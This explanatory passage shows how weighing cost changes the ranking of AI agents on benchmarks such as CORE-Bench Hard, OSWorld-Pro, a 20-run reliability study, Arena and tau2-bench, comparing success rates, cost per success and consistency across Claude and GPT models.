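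Taking cost into account can change which agent ranks first. The *Claude Code* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists four Claude models run with the same harness on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks that involve reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 77.8%, and cost $87.16 to run. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 62.2% of tasks for $68.33. That is $2.44 per success, compared with $2.49 for Opus 4.5, so ranking by cost per success would put Sonnet 4.5 first and Opus 4.5 second. The older Opus 4.1 was both the most expensive and the least successful of the four, costing $331.79 and succeeding on 42.2%.

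Models can also rank differently on different measures of efficiency. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged only 42.2 steps per task but wrote about 125,000 tokens, possibly because it combined several actions in each step. Among models with similar performance, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.51 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $9.56.

Requiring reliability can also change a cost ranking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at $0.127. When the researchers instead divided each model's total spending by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 came first at $6.80 and Sol came third. GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth to second.

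The two costs together show how consistent a model was. The share of a model's successes that came from tasks it always solved equals 20 times its cost per success, divided by its cost per task solved every time. This share is about 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 cost more by both measures, but a larger share of its successes came from tasks a user could count on it to solve.

When a better agent costs more, the choice depends on how much success is worth. In August, Arena (2026), which ranks models on tasks its users bring, listed Claude Opus 5 at a net improvement of 12.19% for $1.78 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol at 10.86% for $1.38.

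Huang compared four older systems on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, by subtracting a penalty for cost from each system's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first if a success is worth more than about $19, and o4-mini overtakes it below that. But the four success rates were too close to show that any system succeeded more often than another, so the $19 threshold is also uncertain.
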